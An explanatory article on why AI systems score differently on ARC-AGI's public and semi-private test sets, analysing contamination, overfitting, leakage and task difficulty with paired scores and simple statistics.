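# The gap between public and semi-private ARC-AGI scores

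## What are ARC-AGI's public, semi-private and private test sets?

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024, now runs the series and a yearly prize competition.

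ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it has never seen, so it matters who has had access to them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, Chollet assumed that neither the test-taker nor its developer knew anything about the evaluation tasks beforehand, and kept some of them secret to enforce this. Every later version has also had both public and hidden test tasks. Many systems score lower on the hidden tasks. This may be because the systems were fitted to the public tasks, or only because the hidden tasks are harder.

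### The tasks

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same format. Each task begins with a few demonstration pairs, usually three. Each pair has an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, stored in the data files as the digits 0 to 9. The solver then receives a test input without its output and has to produce the matching output grid, including its height and width.

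ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has an example that uses two-by-two grids. In each of three demonstrations, the input has one coloured cell and the output fills the whole grid with that colour. The cell is colour 1 at the top left in one demonstration, colour 4 at the bottom left in another, and colour 6 in the last. The test input has one cell of colour 8 at the bottom right, so the answer is a grid full of colour 8, and the cell's position does not matter. Real tasks are bigger and less obvious. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule from the first version. One task from the second version requires the solver to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape.

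An output is correct only if every cell is correct. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, down from three in the 2019 paper. Some tasks have more than one test input, and the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 in total. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the score as the average over tasks of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly, so a solver that gets one of a task's two test inputs right earns half credit for that task.

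ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and must work out each game by trying actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so a percentage score is not the share of puzzles solved.

### The sets and their sizes

| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
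|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 demonstration games | 55 games | 55 games |

Sources differ on how many training tasks ARC-AGI-2 has. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400, "imported from ARC-AGI-1", and omits the public evaluation set. *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2*, ARC Prize's description of the data files, lists 1,000, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some new. The guide and Nguyen and Trinh also give 1,000. That is the better figure to use because it matches the number of files a developer downloads. The 400 appears to be the size of the ARC-AGI-1 training set, carried over.

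The comparison of public and hidden scores is between the public evaluation set and the hidden sets (semi-private and private). It excludes the training tasks, which teach the format and basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and range from very easy to very hard.

Anyone can download the public evaluation set with its answers. The guide asks developers not to study these tasks while building a system, or repeatedly adjust an algorithm based on its score on them. ARC Prize cannot enforce this, as the ARC-AGI-3 report acknowledges for the public games.

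The private set is the most tightly restricted. Only a few trusted parties have access to it, and ARC Prize uses it to score entries in its competition. Competitors submit code rather than answers, and the competition platform, Kaggle, runs the code on machines with no internet connection. In the 2025 contest, each entry had twelve hours to attempt all 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Entrants saw their semi-private score after every submission, but the private score, which decided the final ranking, stayed secret until the contest closed.

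ARC Prize shares semi-private tasks more widely than private ones, because it also sends them to the companies whose models it tests. The foundation's donors, which include AI labs, get no privileged access to either hidden set. For ARC-AGI-3, Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results for the 25 public games but only overall scores for the rest, so outside researchers cannot check which hidden games a system failed.

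### Why ARC Prize added a semi-private set

Until 2024, there was no safe way to test the best-known commercial models on hidden tasks. A closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o runs only on servers its maker controls, so testing it means sending the tasks there. The competition forbids internet access, so these models cannot enter, and testing them on the private set outside the competition would have exposed the tasks used to decide the prizes.

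In June 2024, ARC Prize responded by adding a second leaderboard, described in its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The leaderboard allowed internet access and ranked systems by their score on the public evaluation set. Anyone could have tuned a system on those tasks, so on 12 June, a day after the competition opened, ARC Prize (2024) announced that it would also run submissions on a new semi-private set and look for "good score agreement" between the two sets.

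ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page says the foundation selected the 100 semi-private tasks by hand. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a program-writing ARC solver, traces them to the 200 secret tasks of the 2019 release, of which the other 100 form today's private set. Both accounts can be true. If *MADIL* is right, the tasks were five years old before any company's server received them.

The semi-private set began as a check on public scores, but the foundation's main leaderboard now uses it to report results for commercial models. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a semi-private score of 62.7% for that model with the standard harness (the software around a model that presents tasks, keeps notes and collects answers).

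The semi-private set is called "semi" because its tasks are not fully secure. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's testing policy requires every company whose model it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy of the tasks. The foundation also leaves web search off, because a model's search queries could expose hidden tasks on the open web. ARC Prize acknowledges in the policy that some leakage is still possible over time.

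### The gap and what can move it

The gap here is the public evaluation score minus the hidden score, in percentage points. A system that scores 50% on public tasks and 42% on semi-private ones has a gap of 8 points. The gap is negative if the hidden score is higher.

Contamination is the presence of public tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It can easily happen because many language models train on code from GitHub, which hosts the public ARC tasks, their answers and programs from past contests. ARC Prize found signs of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour scheme. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained plenty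 of ARC material. That is a fair inference, but the colours alone can't establish whether the material included the evaluation tasks or only the training tasks and people's write-ups.

Overfitting happens when a system is fitted to particular tasks in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Training can cause it, and so can a developer's tuning, even without training. ARC Prize deliberately built an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying the recorded moves of human players. The harness would have no moves to replay on a game that nobody has recorded.

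Milder cases are harder to interpret. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes harnesses that researchers hired by the foundation built around three public games. The foundation then tested their work on the whole public set. One harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. These two results show only that the harness helped very unevenly. The foundation takes them as clear evidence that such engineering does not transfer from games the builders had seen to games they had not, but neither game is among the three it names as targets.

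The same report also objects to what it calls domain-specific overfitting, where a developer prepares a system for ARC-AGI games in general, for instance by training it on thousands of similar games. This preparation can raise public and hidden scores together, so that no gap appears.

Leakage is the escape of information about the hidden tasks, either through servers that receive them or through the scores that ARC Prize reports. All four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. If a competitor changes one part of a program, resubmits it and sees the score rise by one point, they learn that the change probably solves a hidden task, without seeing that task. One such hint reveals little, but over thousands of submissions programs can become tailored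 to those 100 tasks.

Contamination with public tasks and overfitting to them raise the public score, which widens the gap. Leakage of hidden tasks raises the hidden score, which narrows the gap, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. Harder hidden tasks also widen the gap, even when nothing is wrong with the system.

### The agreement rule

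ARC Prize limits how far apart the two scores may lie before it refuses a submission. When ARC Prize announced the semi-private set in June 2024, it asked for "good score agreement" without naming a figure. The November 2026 policy supplies figures. It accepts a new score when the two sets are "in good agreement", and it defines agreement separately for each version of the benchmark:

| Version | Largest difference accepted | Score ARC Prize expects to be higher |
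|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | neither |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | semi-private |

According to the policy, the limits differ because the gap in difficulty between public and semi-private tasks varies by version. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation calibrated the sets by testing candidate tasks on members of the public and sorting the tasks so that people would find each set equally hard. Average human accuracy differs by at most one point between sets. On its *ARC-AGI-2* page, ARC Prize therefore expects AI scores to agree within one point as well, "assuming no overfitting", so a limit of three points leaves some slack. Three points is equivalent to 3.6 tasks on a 120-task set, while the ten-point limit for ARC-AGI-1 is equivalent to ten of its 100 semi-private tasks.

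For ARC-AGI-3, public scores are expected to be lower than semi-private scores, because the policy describes the public games as harder. The April 2026 technical report had described them as easier. This reversal affects whether the gap can be read as a sign of overfitting.

The limits apply to the absolute difference, whichever score is higher. An ARC-AGI-1 entry would fail if it scored 12 points higher or lower on the hidden tasks. The rule is one of the policy's conditions for outside submissions, which are open-source solutions that developers send in and ARC Prize selects for verification. For commercial models that the foundation tests itself, the policy states no maximum difference and says only that ARC Prize tracks the gap over time. As a safeguard, it instead requires a company offering a commercial model to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a firm with that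 many paying customers has good reason to build a model that works on more than one benchmark.

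## How far do scores fall from the public set to the hidden ones?

On ARC-AGI-1, most systems with both scores do worse on the semi-private set, usually by three to nine points. The few known gaps on ARC-AGI-2 are smaller, about three points or less. Both ranges are based on few systems, because most developers publish only one of the two scores.

### Paired scores on ARC-AGI-1

Most of the score pairs below date from 2024. The main source is *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on that year's contest. The icecuber pair comes from ARC Prize's June 2024 leaderboard announcement, and the o1-mini pair from *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). The scores for o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). Those for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) come from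 *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, August 2025).

| System | Year | Public | Semi-private | Gap (points) | Gap as share of public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 2024 | 39% | 17% | 22 | 56% |
| Akyürek et al. (MIT and Cornell) | 2024 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 24% |
| HRM | 2025 | 41% | 32% | 9 | 22% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | 2024 | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 | 9% |
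| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 33% |
| Jeremy Berman | 2024 | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9% | 5% | 4 | 44% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task | 2024 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 44% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.3 | 26% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 21.2% | 18% | 3.2 | 15% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 2024 | 42% | 43% | −1 | −2% |

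Eleven of the twelve results are lower on the semi-private set. The median gap is about 4.5 points, but icecuber and the MIT–Cornell entry raise the mean to 6.9.

The systems work in very different ways:

- icecuber won the first ARC competition in 2020 and uses no language model. It searches by brute force for a program that turns each demonstration input into its output.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and the two o1 models are commercial language models. ARC Prize gave all five the same plain prompt.
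- Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 2,000 Python programs per task, ran them on the demonstrations and had the model debug the most promising ones.
- Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per task, in rounds that each built on the best functions so far.
- The MIT–Cornell team used test-time training, which means fine-tuning a language model on a task's demonstrations just before it answers that task. They combined this with models that write programs.
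- o3-preview reasons at length and produces many candidate answers, or samples, per task. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks.
- HRM is a small network with 27 million parameters. It trains on the demonstrations of the tasks it will have to answer and refines each answer repeatedly.

Berman's and Greenblatt's systems use models that the table also lists on their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone keeps two thirds of its public score on the semi-private tasks, while Berman's system, which uses it, keeps 92%. GPT-4o alone keeps 56%, while Greenblatt's system, which uses it, loses nothing. In these two cases, adding a program search raised both the public and semi-private scores by a lot without widening the gap.

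HRM's developers reported the 41% score, and ARC Prize approximately reproduced it. ARC Prize called the nine-point drop "on the high side of normal variation".

### Points and percentages

A gap that is small in points can be a large share of the public score. GPT-4o and the larger o3-preview run both lose four points, which is 44% of GPT-4o's public score and 4% of o3-preview's.

Measuring the gap in points understates the drop for weak systems, because their public scores are already low. Gemini 1.5 could have failed every semi-private task and still shown a gap of only eight points, within ARC Prize's ten-point limit. The relative drop corrects for this, but at low scores it depends on a handful of tasks. GPT-4o's 5% is equivalent to five of the 100 semi-private tasks, and two more correct answers would have halved its relative drop, from 44% to 22%.

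Near the top of the scale, both measures shrink because few failures remain. o3-preview's gap fell from 7.1 points with 6 samples to 4 points with 1,024, but the extra computing did not bring its failure rates on the two sets proportionally closer. With 6 samples, it failed 17.2% of public tasks and 24.3% of semi-private ones, or 41% more. With 1,024 samples, it failed 8.5% and 12.5%, or 47% more.

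In the larger run, o3-preview also used more computing per task on the semi-private set than on the public one. ARC Prize's published totals work out to about 57 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per semi-private task and 24 million per public task, though the number of samples was the same.

### Why did ARC Prize list an entry over its own limit?

In the 2024 technical report, Chollet and colleagues say they consider scores overfit when the public and semi-private results differ by more than ten points. They list the MIT–Cornell entry second on the leaderboard even though its scores differ by 15.3 points, and they don't explain why. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the entry at some length without mentioning its 62.8% public score or the gap.

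The public score of 53% in that post is for the MIT team's method alone, so the 5.5-point gap between it and the joint entry's 47.5% compares two different systems. The joint entry added the Cornell team's work, including 400,000 synthetic training tasks, and ARC Prize's final results for 2024 again pair its 47.5% with a public score of 62.8%.

The most likely explanation is that the limit worked differently in 2024. In its 2024 wording, ARC Prize labels such scores as overfit but does not say it will remove them. Under its November 2026 policy, agreement is a condition for acceptance. This explanation is an inference from the two texts, since ARC Prize does not explain the listing in either 2024 document.

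The gap for Greenblatt's result also depends on which public score one uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ARC systems, lists the score as 50%, citing Greenblatt's own write-up, while ARC Prize lists it as 42%. Using 50% would make the gap seven points instead of minus one.

### Systems with scores on all three sets

Two ARC-AGI-1 systems have a private score as well:

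| System | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | 72.5% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | about 20% |

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, also used test-time training. They chose between candidate answers by checking which ones stayed the same when the program transformed the task, for example by presenting it differently.

For both systems, nearly all of the fall is between the public set and the hidden ones. Each system scored 19 points lower on the private set than on the public set. Its scores on the two hidden sets differ by only two or three points, and each system did better on a different hidden set, so these results aren't evidence that one hidden set is harder than the other.

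The ARChitects' public score is less certain than their private one. Chollet and colleagues record it as 72.5 out of 100 tasks, but the public evaluation set has 400, so the score may come from a sample. Vahdati and colleagues give 72.5% in one passage and 60.5% in another. The lower figure would reduce the gap to the semi-private set from 16.5 points to 4.5.

### ARC-AGI-2

Johan Land's solver is one of the few high-scoring ARC-AGI-2 systems with both a public and a semi-private score. It uses three commercial models to write programs for each task and further models to rank the results. It scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, a gap of 3.2 points, or 4% of the public score. This exceeds the three points that ARC Prize's November 2026 policy allows by the equivalent of a quarter of one task.

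Poetiq, a company whose system repeatedly revises answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, has a verified score of 54%. Vahdati and colleagues give no public score to compare with it, so we can't calculate Poetiq's drop here.

Nguyen and Trinh provide the comparison with the most similar test conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, on its own correct solutions and gave it one long and one shorter attempt at each test input. It scored 44.5% on the public set and 44.03% on the semi-private set. The training data included solutions to 61 of the 120 public tasks, which could have raised the public score. But on 30 public tasks they kept out of training, the model scored 42.5%, slightly below its semi-private score. The test conditions were not identical, because the long attempt was somewhat shorter on the semi-private set.

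The same paper has an example of how test conditions can produce a large gap. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49.86% on the public tasks with no time limit, but only 26.81% on the semi-private tasks under the contest's twelve-hour limit. ARC Prize tested the original model on the semi-private set without that limit and measured 42.36%, so most of the 23-point difference probably comes from the time limit. The remaining 7.5 points may partly reflect different software, because Nguyen and Trinh had fixed a fault that made the model stop mid-reasoning.

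Scores also vary by chance. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical runs of another, smaller model on the semi-private set, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. They calculate that the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If other systems vary as much, a gap of two or three points between a single pair of scores could be due to chance.

The relative drop is still worth reporting because a gap of a few points can be a large share of a small model's score. According to *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, a secondary source, a version of the Tiny Recursive Model trained by McGovern scored roughly 10% on the public set and 6.67% on the semi-private set. Its gap in points is about the same as Land's, but it lost about a third of its score. HRM may have lost an even larger share. ARC Prize measured it at 2% on the semi-private set, while Vahdati and colleagues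 cite 5% from its developers but don't say which set that figure is for.

Scores can also differ between the two hidden sets. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, scored 24.03% on the private set. Nguyen and Trinh also cite 27.64% for it on hidden tasks, probably the semi-private score that entrants could see during the contest.

### What the March 2026 survey found

Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches to ARC-AGI, but only 11 of the papers reported both public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the mean drop from public to semi-private was 10.8 points and the median was 6.1. Individual results ranged from a 5.0-point gain to a 37.8-point drop. On ARC-AGI-2, the mean drop was 2.0 points.

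Other parts of the survey are inconsistent with these figures. According to the text on the same chart, 13 of 66 papers report both scores, with drops of "10–20%". Another passage mentions only three systems with both scores. A separate chart shows eight such systems on ARC-AGI-1, all scoring between 5 and 38 points lower on the semi-private set. That cannot be right if one of them scored five points higher, and a minus sign may have been lost.

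Some of the confusion probably comes from updates, since the authors describe the survey as a living document. But adding papers would not explain why the number with both scores fell from 13 to 11. The figures printed with the chart are the most specific and the best to use. They also contradict the claim that drops of 10 to 20 points are typical, because half of the ARC-AGI-1 systems lost 6.1 points or less.

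Vahdati and colleagues do not name the system that lost 37.8 points. It is not in the tables above, where the largest gap is 22 points. The median is a better guide to what a typical system loses, because this one result raises the mean substantially. If the mean covers the eight systems in the separate chart, leaving out the 37.8 lowers it from 10.8 to 6.9.

### Why most systems have only one score

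ARC Prize runs and verifies the semi-private results on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, while developers report their own scores on public tasks. A developer can therefore publish a public score without getting a semi-private one.

The largest companies' models usually have no reported score on the public set. Vahdati and colleagues note that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 have only semi-private results. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) likewise gives semi-private scores of 15.8% for R1 and 14% for R1-Zero, but no public scores. In the 2025 technical report, Chollet and colleagues say they report top scores only on the hidden sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. This makes the top scores more trustworthy but leaves little evidence about the gap for the strongest models.

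It also means that the average public and semi-private scores come from different groups of systems. In the survey, the median ARC-AGI-1 score is 25.6% on the public set and 54.5% on the semi-private set. The hidden tasks look easier only because the semi-private group contains many of the strongest commercial models.

Vahdati and colleagues suspect that the drops are larger where scores are missing. They have no data on the unreported results, but this is plausible because a developer whose system did badly on hidden tasks has little reason to publicise it. Researchers could fill in some of the missing pairs by calculating public scores from the attempts that ARC Prize has released on public evaluation tasks and comparing them with the semi-private scores on its leaderboard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* page collects these attempts for 80 models or model settings.

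## Does the fall show overfitting, or are the hidden tasks harder?

On ARC-AGI-1, the best single explanation for the typical drop is that the hidden tasks are harder, though overfitting probably adds to it for some systems. There isn't enough evidence to say how much each cause contributes to any one system's gap. On ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize used human testing to match the sets' difficulty, the few gaps at middling or high scores are much smaller.

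ARC Prize saw the problem as soon as it had semi-private scores. In the June 2024 leaderboard announcement, ARC Prize wrote that it had intended all evaluation sets to be equally hard, but that the public one appeared to be easier. It did not know why, and it listed four possible reasons:

- The sets are small, so scores vary by chance.
- Models have seen public tasks in training.
- Solutions are overfitted to the public examples.
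- Nobody had calibrated the difficulty of the sets, and the public set came first.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different patterns in the scores. Chance can move a score in either direction. Contamination can raise the public score only for systems that contain a trained model, and tuning can raise it only if a developer worked with the public tasks. Harder hidden tasks should lower the semi-private score of nearly every system.

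### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose that each set is a random draw from one large pool of tasks, and that a system can solve a share *p* of the pool. Each task is then a yes-or-no outcome with variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a purely random difference, is therefore

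√( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of public and hidden tasks. For a system that solves half the pool, this is 5.6 points on ARC-AGI-1 (400 and 100 tasks) and 6.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 (120 and 120). Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time.

By this measure, icecuber's 22-point drop is about 4 standard errors and the MIT–Cornell entry's 15.3-point drop is about 2.8, so chance is a poor explanation for either. The other ten ARC-AGI-1 results with paired scores are all within 1.7 standard errors, so none is convincing evidence by itself. The ARChitects' gap is between 0.8 and 3.2 standard errors, depending on which public score is right and how many tasks it covers.

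Eleven of those twelve results fell. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eleven would fall only about 0.3% of the time, but they are not independent. Every system faced the same 100 semi-private tasks, so if those tasks happen to include many hard ones, all the scores fall together. Some of the systems also share a model.

A set of 100 tasks can turn out harder by chance, and it is then harder for every system that takes it. Chollet suggested in 2024 that the private tasks might be harder on average, either as a fluke of a small set or because he had created them last.

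### How much harder would the hidden tasks have to be?

A harder set of tasks lowers different systems' scores by different numbers of points, since a system that scores 9% can lose at most 9. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are easier to work with. If one set is harder by a constant amount in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), every system's odds of solving a task shrink by the same factor.

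Lowering the log-odds by 0.6 multiplies the odds by 0.55. A system that scores 50% on public tasks has odds of 1, which fall to 0.55, or 35%, a loss of 15 points. A system that scores 95% has odds of 19, which fall to 10.4, or 91%, a loss of only 4 points. The value of 0.6 is an illustration, chosen because it fits several of the scores below, and is not a published estimate.

| System | Public | Semi-private, if 0.6 harder | Actual semi-private |
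|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5.1% | 5% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 12.7% | 14% |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 12.9% | 18% |
| icecuber | 39% | 26.0% | 17% |
| HRM | 41% | 27.6% | 32% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 28.4% | 43% |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 43.6% | 53.6% |
| Akyürek et al. (MIT and Cornell) | 62.8% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
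| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 85.5% | 87.5% |

The same shift that takes GPT-4o from 9% to 5% takes the MIT–Cornell entry from 62.8% to 48%. The entry's drop exceeded ARC Prize's ten-point limit, but one would expect a drop of that size from harder tasks even without overfitting.

The fit is bad for three systems. Berman's solver scored 10 points higher than expected, Greenblatt's scored 15 points higher, and icecuber scored 9 points lower. Berman's solver and icecuber are each just under two standard errors from their expected scores, so chance could explain those gaps. Greenblatt's solver is about three standard errors away, which is rare for a single result but less rare for the most extreme of twelve.

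The shift of 0.6 is also rather high, since the shifts that would fit each system exactly have a median of about 0.43. The two o3-preview runs need almost the same shift, 0.44 and 0.43, so the larger run's smaller gap is not evidence that it generalised better.

None of this rules out contamination. If training on the public tasks raised every language model's odds of solving them by a similar factor, the scores would look much the same. The four systems that fit best all contain a language model.

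### icecuber and Greenblatt's solver

Systems built in different ways can help to separate the explanations, because not every cause can reach every system.

| | icecuber | Five plainly prompted models | Greenblatt's solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could contamination raise the public score? | no | yes | yes |
| Could tuning on public tasks raise it? | yes | hardly | a little |
| Would harder hidden tasks lower the hidden score? | yes | yes | yes |
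| Share of public score lost | 56% | 15–44% | none |

icecuber contains no trained model, so contamination cannot explain its drop. Tuning could. The public evaluation tasks were available when its author wrote it in 2020, and an author who studies them can choose operations that happen to solve them.

Harder tasks could also explain why icecuber's score fell more than the others. Icecuber tries out combinations of basic operations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with program length. Chollet and colleagues write in the 2024 technical report that this prevents brute-force search from scaling to complex programs on its own. If the hidden tasks need even slightly longer programs, icecuber would lose more than a system that can narrow its search. Its drop, the largest in the table, is therefore not clear evidence of overfitting, even though it would count as overfitting under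 ARC Prize's 2024 rule.

Greenblatt's solver, by contrast, did no worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. It relies on GPT-4o, which may have seen the public tasks and their solutions in training. If the solver had depended much on recalling them, its score should have fallen on the semi-private tasks.

Greenblatt also had little chance to overfit by tuning. He developed the solver mainly on the training tasks, did a small amount of work on 100 public evaluation tasks, and measured his 50% score on other public tasks. That run used about 8,000 programs per task, while the run that ARC Prize lists at 42% used about 2,000. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, so using a quarter as many should lower the score by about 6. That explains most of the difference between 50% and 42%, and makes 42% the better score to compare with the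 semi-private 43%.

Tuning solvers to the public tasks cannot explain every drop, because plainly prompted models dropped too. Overfitting may still cause the gap for other solvers, which would explain why Greenblatt's, barely tuned on those tasks, shows none. Contamination could explain the prompted models' drops, but only if it helps GPT-4o when it answers directly and not when it writes programs. That is possible, since Greenblatt's solver tests each program on the demonstrations and so relies less on memorized answers.

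The fall is also hard to explain by harder tasks alone, because they should have lowered Greenblatt's score as well. Part of the answer may be that a set's difficulty depends on the method used to solve it. Chollet and colleagues report that systems that write programs and systems that directly predict the output grid solve noticeably different tasks. A set of 100 tasks could well be harder for direct prediction but no harder for a language model that writes Python.

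### What ARC-AGI-1 lacks

Giving both sets to the same people would help show whether one is harder, but nobody has published such a test for ARC-AGI-1. Two people tried the original private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For the public evaluation set, Chollet and colleagues cite a New York University study in which ten online workers attempted each task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker.

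These results are only weak evidence that the hidden tasks are no harder than the public ones, because they come from different people working under different conditions, and two people who score 97% or more are clearly not typical. The ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues lists the lack of first-party human data on the hidden tasks as a flaw of ARC-AGI-1, and notes that outside studies differ in their participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces.

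The same paper says that the public set "has generally been found to be easier", based on empirical scores. This makes the argument partly circular, because ARC Prize concludes from the fall in AI scores that the hidden tasks are harder, and the harder tasks then explain the fall. Contamination and tuning would also lower the hidden scores relative to the public ones, so only evidence from outside the AI scores can show whether the hidden tasks are harder.

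### The ARC-AGI-2 human study

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize collected that evidence before it sorted the tasks. It had 407 people work alone on computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Participants earned $115 to $150 per session, plus an incentive of $5 for each task they solved.

ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. It then matched the sets by difficulty, which it measured as the share of participants who fully solved each task.

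This is a much better basis for comparison than ARC-AGI-1 has, but the sets are not identical. Between two and ten people attempted each task. If the average was six, each set's human average could be off by about 1.6 points by chance, so the true averages might differ by two points or so. The public set also has older tasks, because ARC Prize preferred to put newly written tasks in the hidden sets and left already public tasks in the public one. People found the sets equally hard, but a model may have trained on some of the older tasks.

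The gaps on ARC-AGI-2 were small, with a mean of 2.0 points in Vahdati and colleagues' survey, against 10.8 on ARC-AGI-1. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because ARC-AGI-2 scores were also much lower. The survey's median public score for ten systems was 8.2%, and at that level even a drop of 0.6 in log-odds would lower the score by only 3.5 points.

Two systems with higher scores are more informative. If ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks were harder by 0.6 logits, Johan Land's solver would have fallen from 76% to about 64%, and Nguyen and Trinh's fine-tuned model from 44.5% to about 31%. They actually scored 72.9% and 44.03%.

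Land's result is especially useful because he tuned the solver on the public evaluation set. Land (2026) explains in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that he used this set to choose the mix of methods, the number of candidate answers and the settings of the models that judge them. The semi-private run also had worse conditions. The zero-data-retention mode of OpenAI's service disables tool calls, so the models that wrote code could not run and correct it as they had on the public tasks. The service was also unstable at the time, causing many requests to fail.

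Tuning, the missing tools and the failed requests should all widen the gap, yet it was only 3.2 points. Land concludes that there was limited overfitting to the public tasks. This is reasonable, but the standard error is 5.6 points, so a single pair of scores cannot rule out a moderate effect.

The smaller gaps have two competing explanations. In its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize attributes the close agreement it expects between scores to calibration. Vahdati and colleagues think the gaps are probably smaller because the semi-private set is recent and few systems have scores on both sets. Having few systems makes the average gap less certain but doesn't explain why it would be small. Recency is a better explanation if the public set is also recent, since developers have had less time to tune on its tasks and the tasks have had less time to enter models' training data. In that case,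 the gap should grow as the tasks age. Land tuned his solver on the public tasks and submitted it nine months after ARC-AGI-2 was released, and the gap was still small. This favours calibration, but it is only one system.

### Why might ARC-AGI-3 run the other way?

ARC-AGI-3 is the only version on which ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher than public ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April 2026 report, *ARC-AGI-3*, but now considers them harder and gives no data to show why. The report may describe what the designers intended, while ARC Prize's policy may reflect the scores that systems later achieved.

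OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness. Its leaderboard score, which comes from the semi-private games, was 7.8%. The public score is higher, as usual, but the 5.5-point gap is too small to show whether the model overfit or the semi-private games are harder. With only 25 public and 55 semi-private games, the standard error at such scores could be as high as 7 points.

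The harness affects the score far more than the choice of set does. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories, the public score rose to 38.3%. That is about 30 points above the 7.8% on the leaderboard, and most of the gap is due to the harness.

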